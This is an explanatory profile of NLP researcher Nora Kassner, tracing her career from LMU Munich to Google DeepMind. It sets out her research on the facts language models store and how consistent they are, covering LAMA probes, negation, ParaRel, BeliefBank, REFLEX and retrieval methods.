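# Nora Kassner: career and research from LMU Munich to Google DeepMind

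## Career and collaborators

Nora Kassner is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. She works on natural language processing, and most of her papers are about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She mainly studies which facts these models learn from their training text and whether their answers are consistent with each other. Before joining Google, she worked at Meta AI and at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit in Seattle. She did her doctoral research at LMU Munich.

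Kassner was at Google DeepMind by February 2024, before she had finished her doctorate. She submitted her thesis on 9 September 2024 and defended it on 14 August 2025.

### From Munich to Google DeepMind

Kassner did her doctoral work at LMU's Center for Information and Language Processing (CIS) under Hinrich Schütze. In the acknowledgments of her dissertation, *Consistency and Completeness of Knowledge Acquired by Language Models* (2025), she thanks Schütze for welcoming her to the field, which suggests she came from another field. She does not say when she started, but the oldest entry on her page in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a November 2019 preprint with Schütze. It became a paper at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main conference.

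Peter Clark of AI2 gave Kassner her first internship. Clark directed the institute's Aristo team and became AI2's interim chief executive on 1 October 2022 (AI2, 2022). Kassner was working with his group by April 2021, when she, Tafjord and colleagues posted *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), which lists her affiliations as AI2 and LMU. That draft became BeliefBank, a system that records a model's answers and corrects the ones that conflict. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023), by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, lists the same two affiliations for her. It continued the BeliefBank project, so its later date is poor evidence of a second stay in Seattle.

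AI2 gave Kassner its Outstanding Intern of the Year award in 2021. In February 2021, AI2 (2021) congratulated Sarah Wiegreffe, Sean MacAvaney and Unnat Jain as the winners for 2020, so Kassner's award must belong to the next round. Wiegreffe's *Selected Honors & Awards* describes the 2020 prize as a gift of $10,000 for two or three interns a year, nominated by their research mentors.

Kassner next worked at Meta AI, first as an intern during her doctorate and later as a research scientist. Her homepage lists both roles but dates neither. The earliest firm date for her work there is May 2022, when Kassner, Petroni and colleagues posted *EDIN* (2022), a paper on teaching an existing system about people and things that are new to it. She listed both Meta AI and LMU as affiliations, which fits an internship but doesn't prove it, because she was still a doctoral student after she took a permanent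 job.

The earliest dated evidence of Kassner at Google DeepMind is a February 2024 paper, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), which gives her a google.com address. The speaker biography for the conference talk on that paper, Underline's *Nora Kassner*, says she "recently joined". Neither source gives the month, nor does her homepage. The homepage suggests she moved in 2023, since it already places her at DeepMind while describing that year's workshops as still in preparation. But people often update the job title on a page and leave the rest alone, so the month remains uncertain.

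The same page is the most direct evidence for her present role, but it is out of date. In March 2026 it described her as a research scientist at DeepMind and still listed an office whose term ended in 2024. Two papers from 2025 add a little support. Both are listed on the page *Nora Kassner* in the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, and both have co-authors from the February 2024 paper. Her post at Google DeepMind is well supported up to 2025 and probable for late 2026.

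### The dissertation

Kassner defended her dissertation eleven months after submitting it. Schütze was the first examiner. The other two, assistant professor Antoine Bosselut and lecturer Pasquale Minervini, had not supervised her. The European Research Council (grant 740516) and the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research (grant 01IS18036A) funded the research. The Munich Center for Machine Learning also supported her doctorate, and its catalogue lists the dissertation under August 2025.

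That date can mislead. The thesis consists of an introduction and eight papers that had already appeared between 2020 and 2023, and most of them study BERT, a model that Google researchers introduced in 2018. The largest model in it, T5, has 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Kassner puts everything since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 outside its scope and leaves it to later work to find out which results carry over to larger models. (She did use ChatGPT as a writing aid for the introduction, and declares it.)

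German rules require doctoral candidates who submit joint papers to state who did what, so Kassner's thesis is unusually informative about her share of the work. The table is based on her declaration.

| Subject of the paper | Year | Who had the idea | Kassner's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a "not" or a misleading cue | 2020 | Kassner | All implementation and evaluation; first draft |
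| Learning rules and facts from artificial text | 2020 | Kassner | Proof of concept; experiments on memorisation; first draft |
| Adding a search of Wikipedia to BERT | 2020 | Kassner | All implementation and evaluation; first draft |
| Answers to reworded questions | 2021 | Yanai Elazar | Part of the dataset; experiments on making a model more consistent |
| The same facts in 53 languages | 2021 | Philipp Dufter | Design of the evaluation; experiments; half of the first draft |
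| BeliefBank | 2021 | Kassner | Implementation, evaluation and dataset; first draft |
| EDIN | 2022 | Nicola Cancedda | Practical design, benchmark, all implementation and evaluation; first draft |
| REFLEX, the successor to BeliefBank | 2023 | The group, from the BeliefBank idea | Implementation and evaluation of the system; much of the writing |

Kassner alone came up with four of the eight ideas, and she also did all the experiments for her two-author papers with Schütze. Her thesis includes the paper on reworded questions, but Elazar conceived that study, ran the main evaluation and wrote the first draft.

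### The people she worked with

Schütze has been her co-author the longest, from the 2019 preprint to two papers in 2023, REFLEX and Glot500. Glot500, a Munich project outside the thesis, extended a language model to 511 languages, most of them with little text available. She shared an office at CIS with Philipp Dufter, and the two published together in 2021. Their study of facts in 53 languages won the Best Short Paper Award at the conference of ACL's European chapter. In a companion paper, they tested whether much simpler word representations could compete with BERT as a store of facts.

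Yanai Elazar contacted Kassner at the 2020 ACL meeting, the first held online. They posted a preprint on reworded questions in February 2021. In July 2022 they posted another, on how the statistics of the training data affect the facts a model produces. Kassner names Elazar and Clark as her most important collaborators apart from her supervisor. She worked with Clark and Oyvind Tafjord, both of AI2, on BeliefBank and REFLEX from 2021 to 2023, and says Clark's outspoken support had an immense effect on her career.

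Kassner's main collaborator at Meta was Nicola Cancedda. They wrote four papers together in 2022 and 2023, three of them on entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a reference work such as Wikipedia. Fabio Petroni, who co-wrote EDIN with her, had led the 2019 study of facts in language models that her first paper with Schütze built on.

Sebastian Riedel, then at Meta AI, co-authored EDIN with Kassner in 2022. By February 2024 both were at Google DeepMind, and Riedel also held a position at University College London (UCL). They have since published three papers with Sohee Yang, of UCL and Google DeepMind, and Mor Geva, of Tel Aviv University and Google Research, one in 2024 and two in 2025. Yang is first author on all three, and Kassner is second or third. The declaration in Kassner's thesis does not cover these papers, so her individual share is harder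 to establish than for the Munich work.

The *Nora Kassner* page lists her as an editor of the proceedings of the sixth and eighth RepL4NLP workshops, held online in August 2021 and in Toronto in July 2023. The workshops cover representation learning, which means finding ways to turn words and sentences into numbers that a computer can work with. From 2022 to 2024 she was secretary of SIGREP, ACL's special interest group for the subject. In 2023 she organised the Big Picture Workshop with Elazar, Allyson Ettinger, Sebastian Ruder and Noah A. Smith. Outside research, she is a member of KI macht Schule ("AI for schools"), a German education initiative.

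### The concepts behind the papers

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the classic way to find the probability of a whole passage is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those that come before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

In the models Kassner studies, a neural network computes these probabilities. The network starts with random parameters, called weights. During training, it receives a stretch of text with a token missing and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing one. The training program then computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. It adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to label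 the text by hand, because the original text contains the missing tokens.

Some language models predict the next word, while others, such as BERT, fill in blanks. To predict "France" in "Paris is the capital of France and lies on the Seine", a next-word model can use only "Paris is the capital of", while a model that fills in blanks can also use the words after the gap, including "Seine". BERT's developers sampled 15 per cent of the tokens in the training text for prediction. They replaced 80 per cent of those with a blank and 10 per cent with random tokens, and left the rest unchanged.

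BERT, a blank-filling model, returns exactly as many tokens as it receives, so it suits one-word answers but can't write an essay. A model that predicts the next word can write text of any length, because it can add each prediction to the text and continue from there. Most recent models work this way. Kassner's early papers in Munich mostly test blank-filling models with questions, while the 2024 study at Google DeepMind uses LLaMA-2, which predicts the next word.

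A network must have stored something about Paris to predict "France" reliably. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the network's parameters rather than looked up. Each fact is spread over many weights, whereas a conventional database has a separate entry for each fact, which an editor can find and correct. Kassner sees advantages in storing knowledge in a network because it needs no manual curation, covers many domains and has room for common sense, which fits badly into the fixed fields of a database. But the knowledge is hard to inspect, control or keep up to date.

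Researchers can test whether a language model has stored a fact by using a cloze question, a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. They take a fact from a database, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and put it into the template "X is the capital of Y" with the last part left out. The result, "Paris is the capital of ___", resembles the text on which a blank-filling model trained, so the model needs no further preparation. The method is easy but imprecise. A model may reasonably complete the sentence with "fashion", which doesn't show whether it has stored the country. A different wording may also bring out a fact that the first one missed, so a poor score on one template doesn't prove that the model lacks the facts tested.

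At Google DeepMind, Kassner has co-written papers on whether a model can take an intermediate reasoning step inside the network without writing it down, which is called latent reasoning. When a model writes the step down before it answers, researchers call it chain of thought. Yang and colleagues use the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person would work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then recall that his mother was called Lula. This is a multi-hop question with two hops, and Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the unstated middle answer that connects the two facts.

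The thesis groups its papers under two themes, consistency and completeness. A model is consistent if its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that answers "yes" to whether a poodle is a dog should also answer "yes" to whether a poodle has a tail. Completeness is the share of possible factual questions that a model can answer. A model may be unable to answer a question because training did not store the fact in its weights or because the fact is newer than its training text.

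## Tests of what early language models know

### The LAMA test

Kassner's first paper builds on LAMA, a test of the facts stored in language models. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned about 51,000 facts into cloze (fill-in-the-blank) questions. Two thirds of the facts came from T-REx, a collection drawn from Wikidata that covers 41 relations, such as a country's capital or a product's maker. The rest covered births and deaths, common sense and the answers to 305 general questions. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". The researchers wrote one template for each T-REx relation and used only facts with one-word answers.

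A model scored a point if it ranked the right word first out of about 21,000. BERT-large, a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, averaged 32.3 per cent across the T-REx relations. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 per cent. A conventional program for extracting facts from text scored 33.8 per cent, but the researchers gave it sentences known to contain the answers. BERT-large did best on one-to-one relations, such as capitals (74.5 per cent). It got only 16.1 per cent of birthplaces right.

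Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might be getting answers right because it had learned from its Wikipedia training data which names tend to appear together, without learning how they are related.

### Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models: Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly* (2019), Kassner and Schütze changed LAMA's questions so that an answer based only on such associations would often be wrong.

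For the first test, they added a "not" to each template by hand, which gave them 42,867 negated questions. They tested five models on both the original and negated versions: two sizes of BERT, two versions of an older model called ELMo, and Transformer-XL, which predicts the next word. No word can correctly complete both a sentence and its negation, so a model that accounts for the "not" should change its answer.

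Kassner and Schütze counted how often the top answer stayed the same. They also compared the model's full ranking of words for the two questions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between a word's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

On T-REx relations with one right answer per question, BERT-large had a correlation of 0.85 and kept the same top answer 45 per cent of the time. The version of ELMo trained on more text did much worse, at 0.96 and 89 per cent.

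The correlation is weaker evidence than the overlap in top answers. Most words suit neither sentence, so two rankings can agree closely even if the few plausible words change places. After a reviewer raised this problem, Kassner and Schütze compared questions with different subjects and different answers, such as where Einstein and Newton were born. Those correlations were significantly lower, except for birth dates and one-to-one relations. The overlap is easier to interpret, because if the answer stays the same, one of the two completed sentences must be false. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the model understood the "not". For birth dates, BERT-large almost never repeated its answer, and many of the models' predictions were nonsense.

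For "Birds can ___", BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61 per cent. The probability rose to about 74 per cent for "Birds cannot ___", where "fly" is wrong. The model did better when "Lexus is owned by ___" became "Lexus is not owned by ___", changing its answer from Toyota to Ferrari.

One possible explanation is that negated sentences are rare in the training text. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained the smaller BERT from scratch on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. Its accuracy was about 90 per cent on sentences it had seen and about 20 per cent on new ones. They then trained it further on sentences labelled true or false, and it classified every new sentence correctly. The network could therefore learn negation, but it hadn't learned it from filling in blanks.

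They based the second test on priming, a psychological effect in which one word influences a person's response to the next. They put a misleading word and a question mark in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. Adding "Talk?" before "Birds can ___" raised the probability of "talk" from about 6 to 82 per cent and lowered that of "fly" from 61 to 8 per cent. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the initial 100 per cent.

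| Misleading word | Example | Fall on T-REx relations with one right answer (points) | Fall on birthplaces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___" | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| The answer to another question about the same relation | "Somalia? Munich is located in ___" | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| A wrong answer that the model had ranked highly | "Prussia? Munich is located in ___" | 59.9 | 99.5 |
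| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?", then remarks such as "Good to know", then the question | 41.2 | 98.4 |

Accuracy could only fall from 100 per cent, so the random words provide a baseline. Plausible wrong answers lowered accuracy far more, even from 20 sentences away. However, a word that has just appeared in ordinary text is likely to appear again, so there was some basis for predicting "Prussia". The test shows how easily a nearby word can override a stored fact, but not that the fact is missing. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a 2021 review of the field, cites two other papers from 2020 with similar evidence, one by Petroni's group.

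### Rewordings and translations

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT and similar models give the same answer when a question is reworded. A person who knows which channel first showed *Homeland*, for example, can name it however the question is worded. Kassner and three others built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations, by adding rewordings to LAMA's templates.

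A relation with n templates has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of wordings to compare. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the model gives the same answer to both wordings. Elazar and colleagues made the task easier by having the model choose from a fixed list of every correct answer in the data for that relation. They measured consistency only on relations with one right answer.

BERT-large was the most consistent model, at 61.1 per cent. It reached 92 per cent on capitals but only 44 per cent on owners. It named Nissan as the company that "produced" the Nissan Livina Geniss, but Renault as the one that "created" it.

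A model can be consistent but wrong, since a program that always gave the most common answer would score 100 per cent for consistency and 23.1 per cent for accuracy. BERT-large got 48.1 per cent of the facts right with LAMA's original templates, but only 29.5 per cent with every wording.

Kassner also tried to make a model more consistent. She trained the smaller BERT further on three relations, with a measure of error that combined two parts:

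L = λ Σ [D(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D(Qₘ‖Qₙ)] + L_blank

Qₙ and Qₘ are the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers under two wordings of a question. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match. The sum covers every pair of wordings. L_blank is the usual error for filling in blanks, and λ sets the balance between the sum and L_blank.

On 25 other relations, consistency rose by 5.8 points to 64.0 per cent, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points to 47.4 per cent. The new part of the formula accounted for only some of this gain, since training on the same sentences without it raised consistency by 2.7 points and accuracy by 1.3. When the researchers dropped the blank-filling part instead, consistency rose to 80.8 per cent but accuracy fell to 16.9 per cent. The improved model did no better than the original on a standard question-answering task, even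 when the questions were reworded. In BeliefBank, her next project on consistency, Kassner corrected a model's answers without changing its weights.

In *Multilingual LAMA* (2021), Kassner, Dufter and Schütze asked multilingual BERT, a single model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, for the same facts in different languages. Dufter translated the templates with Google Translate and the names with existing databases, and Kassner ran the experiments. They kept the 53 languages in which they could translate more than a fifth of the facts.

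The language of the question biased the model's answer. For questions about where various things were created, the most common answer was Germany in German (217 times), Italy in Italian (167), the Netherlands in Dutch (172) and Japan in English (170). The questions covered the same facts in all four languages, so a model that stored each fact independently of language should have given similar answers.

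Multilingual BERT reached at least 60 per cent of its English score in 21 languages and less in the other 32. Taking the answer that most languages agreed on raised its score to 41.1 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent in English alone and 38.5 per cent for the English-only BERT. Kassner and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the biases of different languages cancelling out.

The questions are also skewed. *DLAMA* (2023), which proposes a more culturally diverse test, reports that French is the right answer to 60 per cent of the questions about a person's native language. A model that favours "French" for any reason will therefore score well on these, so total scores are an unreliable guide to how much a model knows. The skew affects the finding of language bias less, because that finding rests on different answers to the same set of questions.

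### What a cloze score can show

Since a single template can miss facts that a model has stored, Petroni and colleagues described LAMA's scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. ParaRel supports this, since BERT-large got 65.7 per cent of the facts right with at least one wording, compared with 48.1 per cent with the original templates. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reported that putting a few completed example sentences before the question also greatly improved predictions.

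The lower-bound argument depends on the assumption that a right answer comes from a stored fact. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021) questioned this assumption in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* by comparing BERT with fastText, a much simpler method. FastText gives each word one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that usually appear near it. To find the country for "Paris", the researchers picked the country whose vector was most similar to that of "Paris". They used only the subject and the list of possible answers, without the question itself.

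FastText, the simpler method, got 41.2 per cent right and BERT 39.6 per cent. Training fastText produced about 0.3 per cent of the carbon emissions of training BERT. But fastText needed a vocabulary of a million entries to beat BERT. With BERT's own vocabulary of 30,000, it got 26.9 per cent. The fixed list also helped fastText, because BERT is good at working out what kind of answer a blank needs, such as a country, and the list removes that advantage. Dufter and colleagues accept that BERT may be the better model for the whole task.

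Even so, the result weakens any claim that a good score on a fixed list shows knowledge of a relation. FastText never receives the wording of the query, so it would be perfectly consistent on ParaRel but would also give the same answer with or without a "not". The ParaRel and Multilingual LAMA scores both come from fixed lists, so they may partly reflect the same kind of association.

### Training on artificial facts

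When a language model answers a factual question correctly, its training text may have stated the fact, or the model may have worked it out from other facts. Testing the finished model can't show which, and it is hard to tell from a training text the size of Wikipedia. For *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), Kassner, Benno Krojer and Schütze therefore wrote the training text themselves. They trained small versions of BERT from scratch on artificial facts that followed logical rules, and held back some of the facts that the rules imply. They could then change the training text and observe the effect on what the models learned.

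They tested six rules. The examples in the table are illustrations, not sentences from the training text.

| Rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | "X works for Y" means the same as "X is an employee of Y" | Learned |
| Implication | If X is a dog, X has a tail | Learned |
| Symmetry | If X is a sibling of Y, Y is a sibling of X | High test score, but the model applied the rule wrongly |
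| Inversion | If X is a parent of Y, Y is a child of X | High test score, but the model applied the rule wrongly |
| Negation | If X is good, X is not bad | High test score, but the model applied the rule wrongly |
| Composition | If X comes from Y and Y is in Z, X comes from Z | The model struggled |

Composition is the only one of the six rules that takes two hops, with Y as the bridge entity; the others need only one starting fact. If a model can't combine facts, its training text has to state every conclusion it is supposed to know, even the obvious ones. The networks in this experiment had far fewer layers and parameters than BERT, so the results don't show that larger models have the same weakness. Kassner returned to two-hop questions with much larger models at Google DeepMind.

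Krojer ran most of these experiments. Kassner ran a second set, on memorisation, in which the training text contained more facts than the model could store. The model was more likely to retain a fact if it appeared often or if similar facts supported it. "Sparrows can fly" fits a pattern that many other birds share, but exceptions such as "Penguins cannot fly" were harder for the model to learn. A high average score on common facts can therefore hide poor knowledge of rare or unusual ones.

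### How newer models compare

All these results come from small models trained from scratch or from models released in 2018 and 2019, so as measurements they are now mainly of historical interest. Another limitation Kassner names in her thesis is that her studies of consistency look only at the models' answers, not at the processes inside them. When she moved from a model with 770 million parameters to one with 11 billion, she needed harder questions to expose contradictions. In 2024 she thought that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made significant progress on the problems in her papers, but that subtler inconsistencies remained.

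Researchers still test models with reworded questions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put each question to at least 18 models, typically in seven to ten forms, close to ParaRel's average of nearly nine templates per relation. The tests now cover mathematics and the use of software tools as well as facts.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tested the reliability of 18 models with 544 questions that people find easy, written in groups of four related questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 85.8 per cent, and the best reached 92.4 per cent.

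These results aren't directly comparable with ParaRel's 61.1 per cent. Kelly and colleagues group closely related tasks, whereas ParaRel rewords a single question. They require every answer in a group to be right, while ParaRel also counts agreement on a wrong answer as consistent. They built each group from a question that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, so the test deliberately concentrates on weak points. Visual perception, which Kassner's early papers don't cover, was involved in 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The results show that strong models can still be unreliable on easy tasks, but they provide little evidence of whether those models contradict themselves on facts.

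The evidence on negation is older. Kassner cites a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues as a sign that the problem had persisted, but models have changed so much since then that it is a poor guide to current ones. One sample question in *Humanity's First Exam* asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture do not have steam rising from them, and several models got it wrong. But Kelly and colleagues class it as a test of counting objects, and the models may have misread the picture rather than the word "not".

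## Systems that add memory and check a model's beliefs

After finding that language models contradict themselves, Kassner built two systems, BeliefBank and REFLEX, to correct the contradictions. Both treat a model's answers as its "beliefs". She counts a model as believing a statement if it generates the statement or answers "yes" when asked whether it is true. She prefers "belief" to "knowledge" because the answer may be wrong, and she warns against taking the human term too literally.

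This definition is loose enough that a model can believe both that a poodle is a dog and that it isn't. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which a model has a robust belief only if its answers to related questions are consistent. Kassner's definition suits her purpose, because a system can repair contradictory beliefs only if the definition allows them.

### BeliefBank

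In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) added a memory outside the language model. It stores the model's answers to yes-or-no questions, each with a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's confidence. The system also has a list of rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". The rules have weights too, because many have exceptions.

When the answers break a rule, the system has to work out what to change. It treats this as a weighted MaxSAT problem, short for "maximum satisfiability". Such a problem consists of a list of requirements that may be impossible to meet all at once, each with a penalty for breaking it. A program called a solver finds the combination of true and false statements with the lowest total penalty. BeliefBank counts the model's original answers as requirements alongside the rules:

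total penalty = λ × (weights of the answers changed) + (weights of the rules broken)

The number λ sets how much the model's answers count against the rules.

Suppose that the model says a poodle is a dog, with a weight of 0.9, but denies that a poodle has a tail, with a weight of 0.6. The rule that dogs have tails has a weight of 0.8, and λ is 1. (All these numbers are invented.) The solver has four options:

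| Option | Total penalty |
|---|---|
| Keep both answers and break the rule | 0.8 |
| Accept that a poodle has a tail | 0.6 |
| Deny that a poodle is a dog | 0.9 |
| Change both answers | 1.5 |

Changing the model's answer to say that the poodle has a tail carries the smallest penalty. If the model's original "no" had a weight of 0.85, the solver would have left the contradiction in place, because breaking the rule would have carried a smaller penalty than changing either answer.

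BeliefBank also feeds stored beliefs back to the model by placing three earlier answers about the same animal or plant before each new question. For example, the model wrongly answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly after a reminder that a swallow is not a fish. Kassner's first paper had shown that a misleading word before a question can override a stored fact, and feedback uses the same sensitivity to correct mistakes. But feedback can also spread mistakes. After the false reminder "A poodle is not a mammal", the model no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

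Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 85 animals and plants. They took 2,612 rules from existing databases, mainly ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense facts. For each animal or plant, they labelled some basic statements as true or false by hand and used the rules to label the rest, which gave them 12,525 statements. The model was a version of T5 that AI2 researchers had trained to answer questions. Kassner and colleagues gave it the questions in ten batches so that later answers could benefit from earlier corrections.

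They measured consistency as the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed. A rule about dogs applies to a poodle only if the model accepts that a poodle is a dog. For accuracy they used the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and R is the share of true statements that it accepts. Most of the statements were false, so a model that always answered "no" would have done well on a simple count of right answers. The unaided model answered "yes" too often. It accepted about 98 per cent of the true statements, but it also accepted many false ones, such as that a poodle is a bathroom, and only about 54 per cent of its "yes" answers were right.

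| System after all ten batches | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With random beliefs about the same animal or plant as feedback | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| With the most relevant beliefs as feedback | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With the solver and relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The full system therefore gained 17.3 points in accuracy and 24.5 in consistency, which Kassner's thesis rounds to about 15 and 25. The gain in consistency is unsurprising, because the solver is designed to satisfy the same rules that determine the consistency score. The gain in accuracy is more informative, but some of it may reflect agreement with the rules rather than with the facts, because the rules also supplied many of the labels that counted as correct.

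Random feedback about the same animal or plant avoids most of this problem because it doesn't use the rules, and it still raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Feedback about other animals and plants made no significant difference, so the benefit came from the content of the feedback and not just from the extra text.

The solver correctly rejected the model's answer that a pine is a vertebrate, because keeping it would have meant rejecting the answer that a pine is a plant, which would have broken many other rules. But several weak rules can together outweigh a strong rule against a conclusion, and this led the solver to wrongly accept that a rat is a cat. Rats have tails and, according to the model's answers, catch mice.

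### REFLEX

BeliefBank can find only the contradictions that its rules cover, and people must supply them. In REFLEX, the model writes the rules itself. For this model, Kassner and colleagues used Entailer, which Tafjord and others had made by training the largest version of T5 to give reasons for statements.

REFLEX answers multiple-choice questions. One question in the paper asks what heating ice does, and the right answer is that it leaves a puddle. The system works through it as follows:

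1. It turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "Heating ice will leave a puddle".
2. It has the model generate reasons that would together imply the statement. Here they are that heating ice makes it melt and that melting ice results in a puddle.
3. It asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons really imply the statement. A model can generate a reason and then reject it.
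4. It looks for reasons for the reasons, down to a depth of five levels, and adds the opposite of each statement.
5. It passes the resulting network, called a belief graph, to a MaxSAT solver, which changes answers or drops rules to reduce the total conflict.

In this case the model rated both reasons as true, and also the rule that they implied a puddle, but it rated the statement that there would be a puddle as false. The solver found that changing this one answer was the lowest-penalty way to remove the contradiction, and REFLEX chose the right option.

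Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three existing question sets. Consistency here means that when the model accepts a set of reasons, it also accepts the conclusion it drew from them.

| Question set | Number of questions | Consistency before and after (%) | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 → 96.1 | 79.4 → 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 → 95.9 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
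| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 → 96.6 | 80.2 → 80.0 |

Consistency started at about 87 per cent and rose by 8 to 11 points, while accuracy hardly changed. The most useful rule was the simplest, that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. When the researchers removed this rule from the solver, consistency on a separate set of questions fell from 96.1 to 90.4 per cent. Removing the model's own reasons lowered it only to 93.8 per cent. Larger models have also made errors with negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites a test in which a 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 answered both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not.

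BeliefBank improved accuracy and REFLEX didn't, probably because of where their rules came from. BeliefBank's rules added information that people had collected and checked. REFLEX corrects a model using rules generated by that same model, which may fail to filter out its own bad rules. For example, it inferred that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and a spider is an animal. Kassner says this noise makes it harder to remove conflicts without losing accuracy. The two systems also used different models and questions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

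The researchers examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30 per cent of them, the model failed to generate a rule it needed. For instance, it concluded that a person can't survive losing a lung because it had no rule that one lung is enough. False beliefs contributed to about another 30 per cent. Bad rules, ambiguous statements and questions with several defensible answers each accounted for about 10 per cent.

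Along with each answer, REFLEX gives a record of the beliefs and rules that led to it. The record accurately describes how the combined system reached its answer, but Kassner and colleagues make no claim about how the language model works inside. They also didn't test whether users find the record helpful. Building it is slow because generating and checking the statements takes about ten seconds per question when as much as possible runs in parallel, and several minutes otherwise. The solver takes less than a millisecond.

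### Supplying missing facts

Kassner connected models to outside text because checking a model's beliefs against each other can't supply facts the model never stored. She calls this problem completeness in her thesis.

Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *BERT-kNN*, gave BERT access to Wikipedia. They hid each word of the encyclopedia in turn and stored the word together with the vector that BERT computed for the gap. To complete "Albert Einstein was born in ___", the system first picks relevant articles by keyword. It then finds the 128 gaps in those articles whose vectors are nearest to that of the blank, and gives the words that filled them a probability, with closer matches counting for more. ("kNN" stands for "k nearest neighbours".) Finally, it mixes this probability with BERT's own:

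P(word) = 0.3 × P_search(word) + 0.7 × P_BERT(word)

Adding the search raised accuracy on the two largest groups of encyclopedic facts in LAMA from 27.7 to 39.4 per cent. BERT-large, with about three times as many parameters, reached only 30.6 without the search. BERT often predicted the right kind of answer, such as a German city, and the search found the right city. On facts from Wikipedia pages created in 2020, after BERT's training, accuracy rose from 18.8 to 27.1 per cent. On common sense, it fell from 15.6 to 11.6 per cent, presumably because an encyclopedia seldom states obvious facts, such as that birds can fly. Kassner notes that retrieval-augmented generation, a related method from the same year, has since become widely used in industry.

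EDIN, her project at Meta, adds missing entries to an entity-linking system. A system built in September 2019, for example, has no entry for COVID-19. Kassner and colleagues gave such a system later news articles to learn from. The system groups mentions that seem to refer to the same thing and treats a group as a new entity if no existing entry is close enough. It then combines the group's sentences into a single vector and uses that as the new entry.

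The system correctly linked 80.3 per cent of mentions of known entities but only 20.8 per cent of mentions of new ones, a gap of almost 60 points. Kassner's thesis gives the gap as about 28 points, which fits a different comparison in the paper. A second system, trained on data up to March 2022, already had entries for the new entities and linked 49.2 per cent of their mentions. Even that system did much worse on them than on older entities, largely because they were rarer in the text.

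The hardest part was recognising what was new. Roughly nine in ten of the groups the system marked as new were false alarms, such as "vaccine" in articles about COVID. It could also make the opposite error, confusing BioNTech with a biotechnology company that was already known.

### Repairs outside the model

Neither BeliefBank nor REFLEX changes the language model's weights, so they avoid retraining and the risk of making the model worse at other tasks. People can also inspect and undo each correction. In a small trial, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the false beliefs in BeliefBank, an average of six, after the first batch. Final accuracy and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting the corrected beliefs.

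Anyone who uses the model without the added system still gets the old answers. REFLEX doesn't even keep its corrections from one question to the next, since it builds a new graph each time. Kassner lists the failure to carry improvements back into the model as a limitation of her thesis.

Other researchers have since tried to train consistency into the model's weights. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) used BeliefBank's data to train a model to favour answers that obey the rules. The trained model was more consistent and more accurate than ConCoRD, a 2022 system that relies on an outside solver, but ConCoRD was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on these facts.

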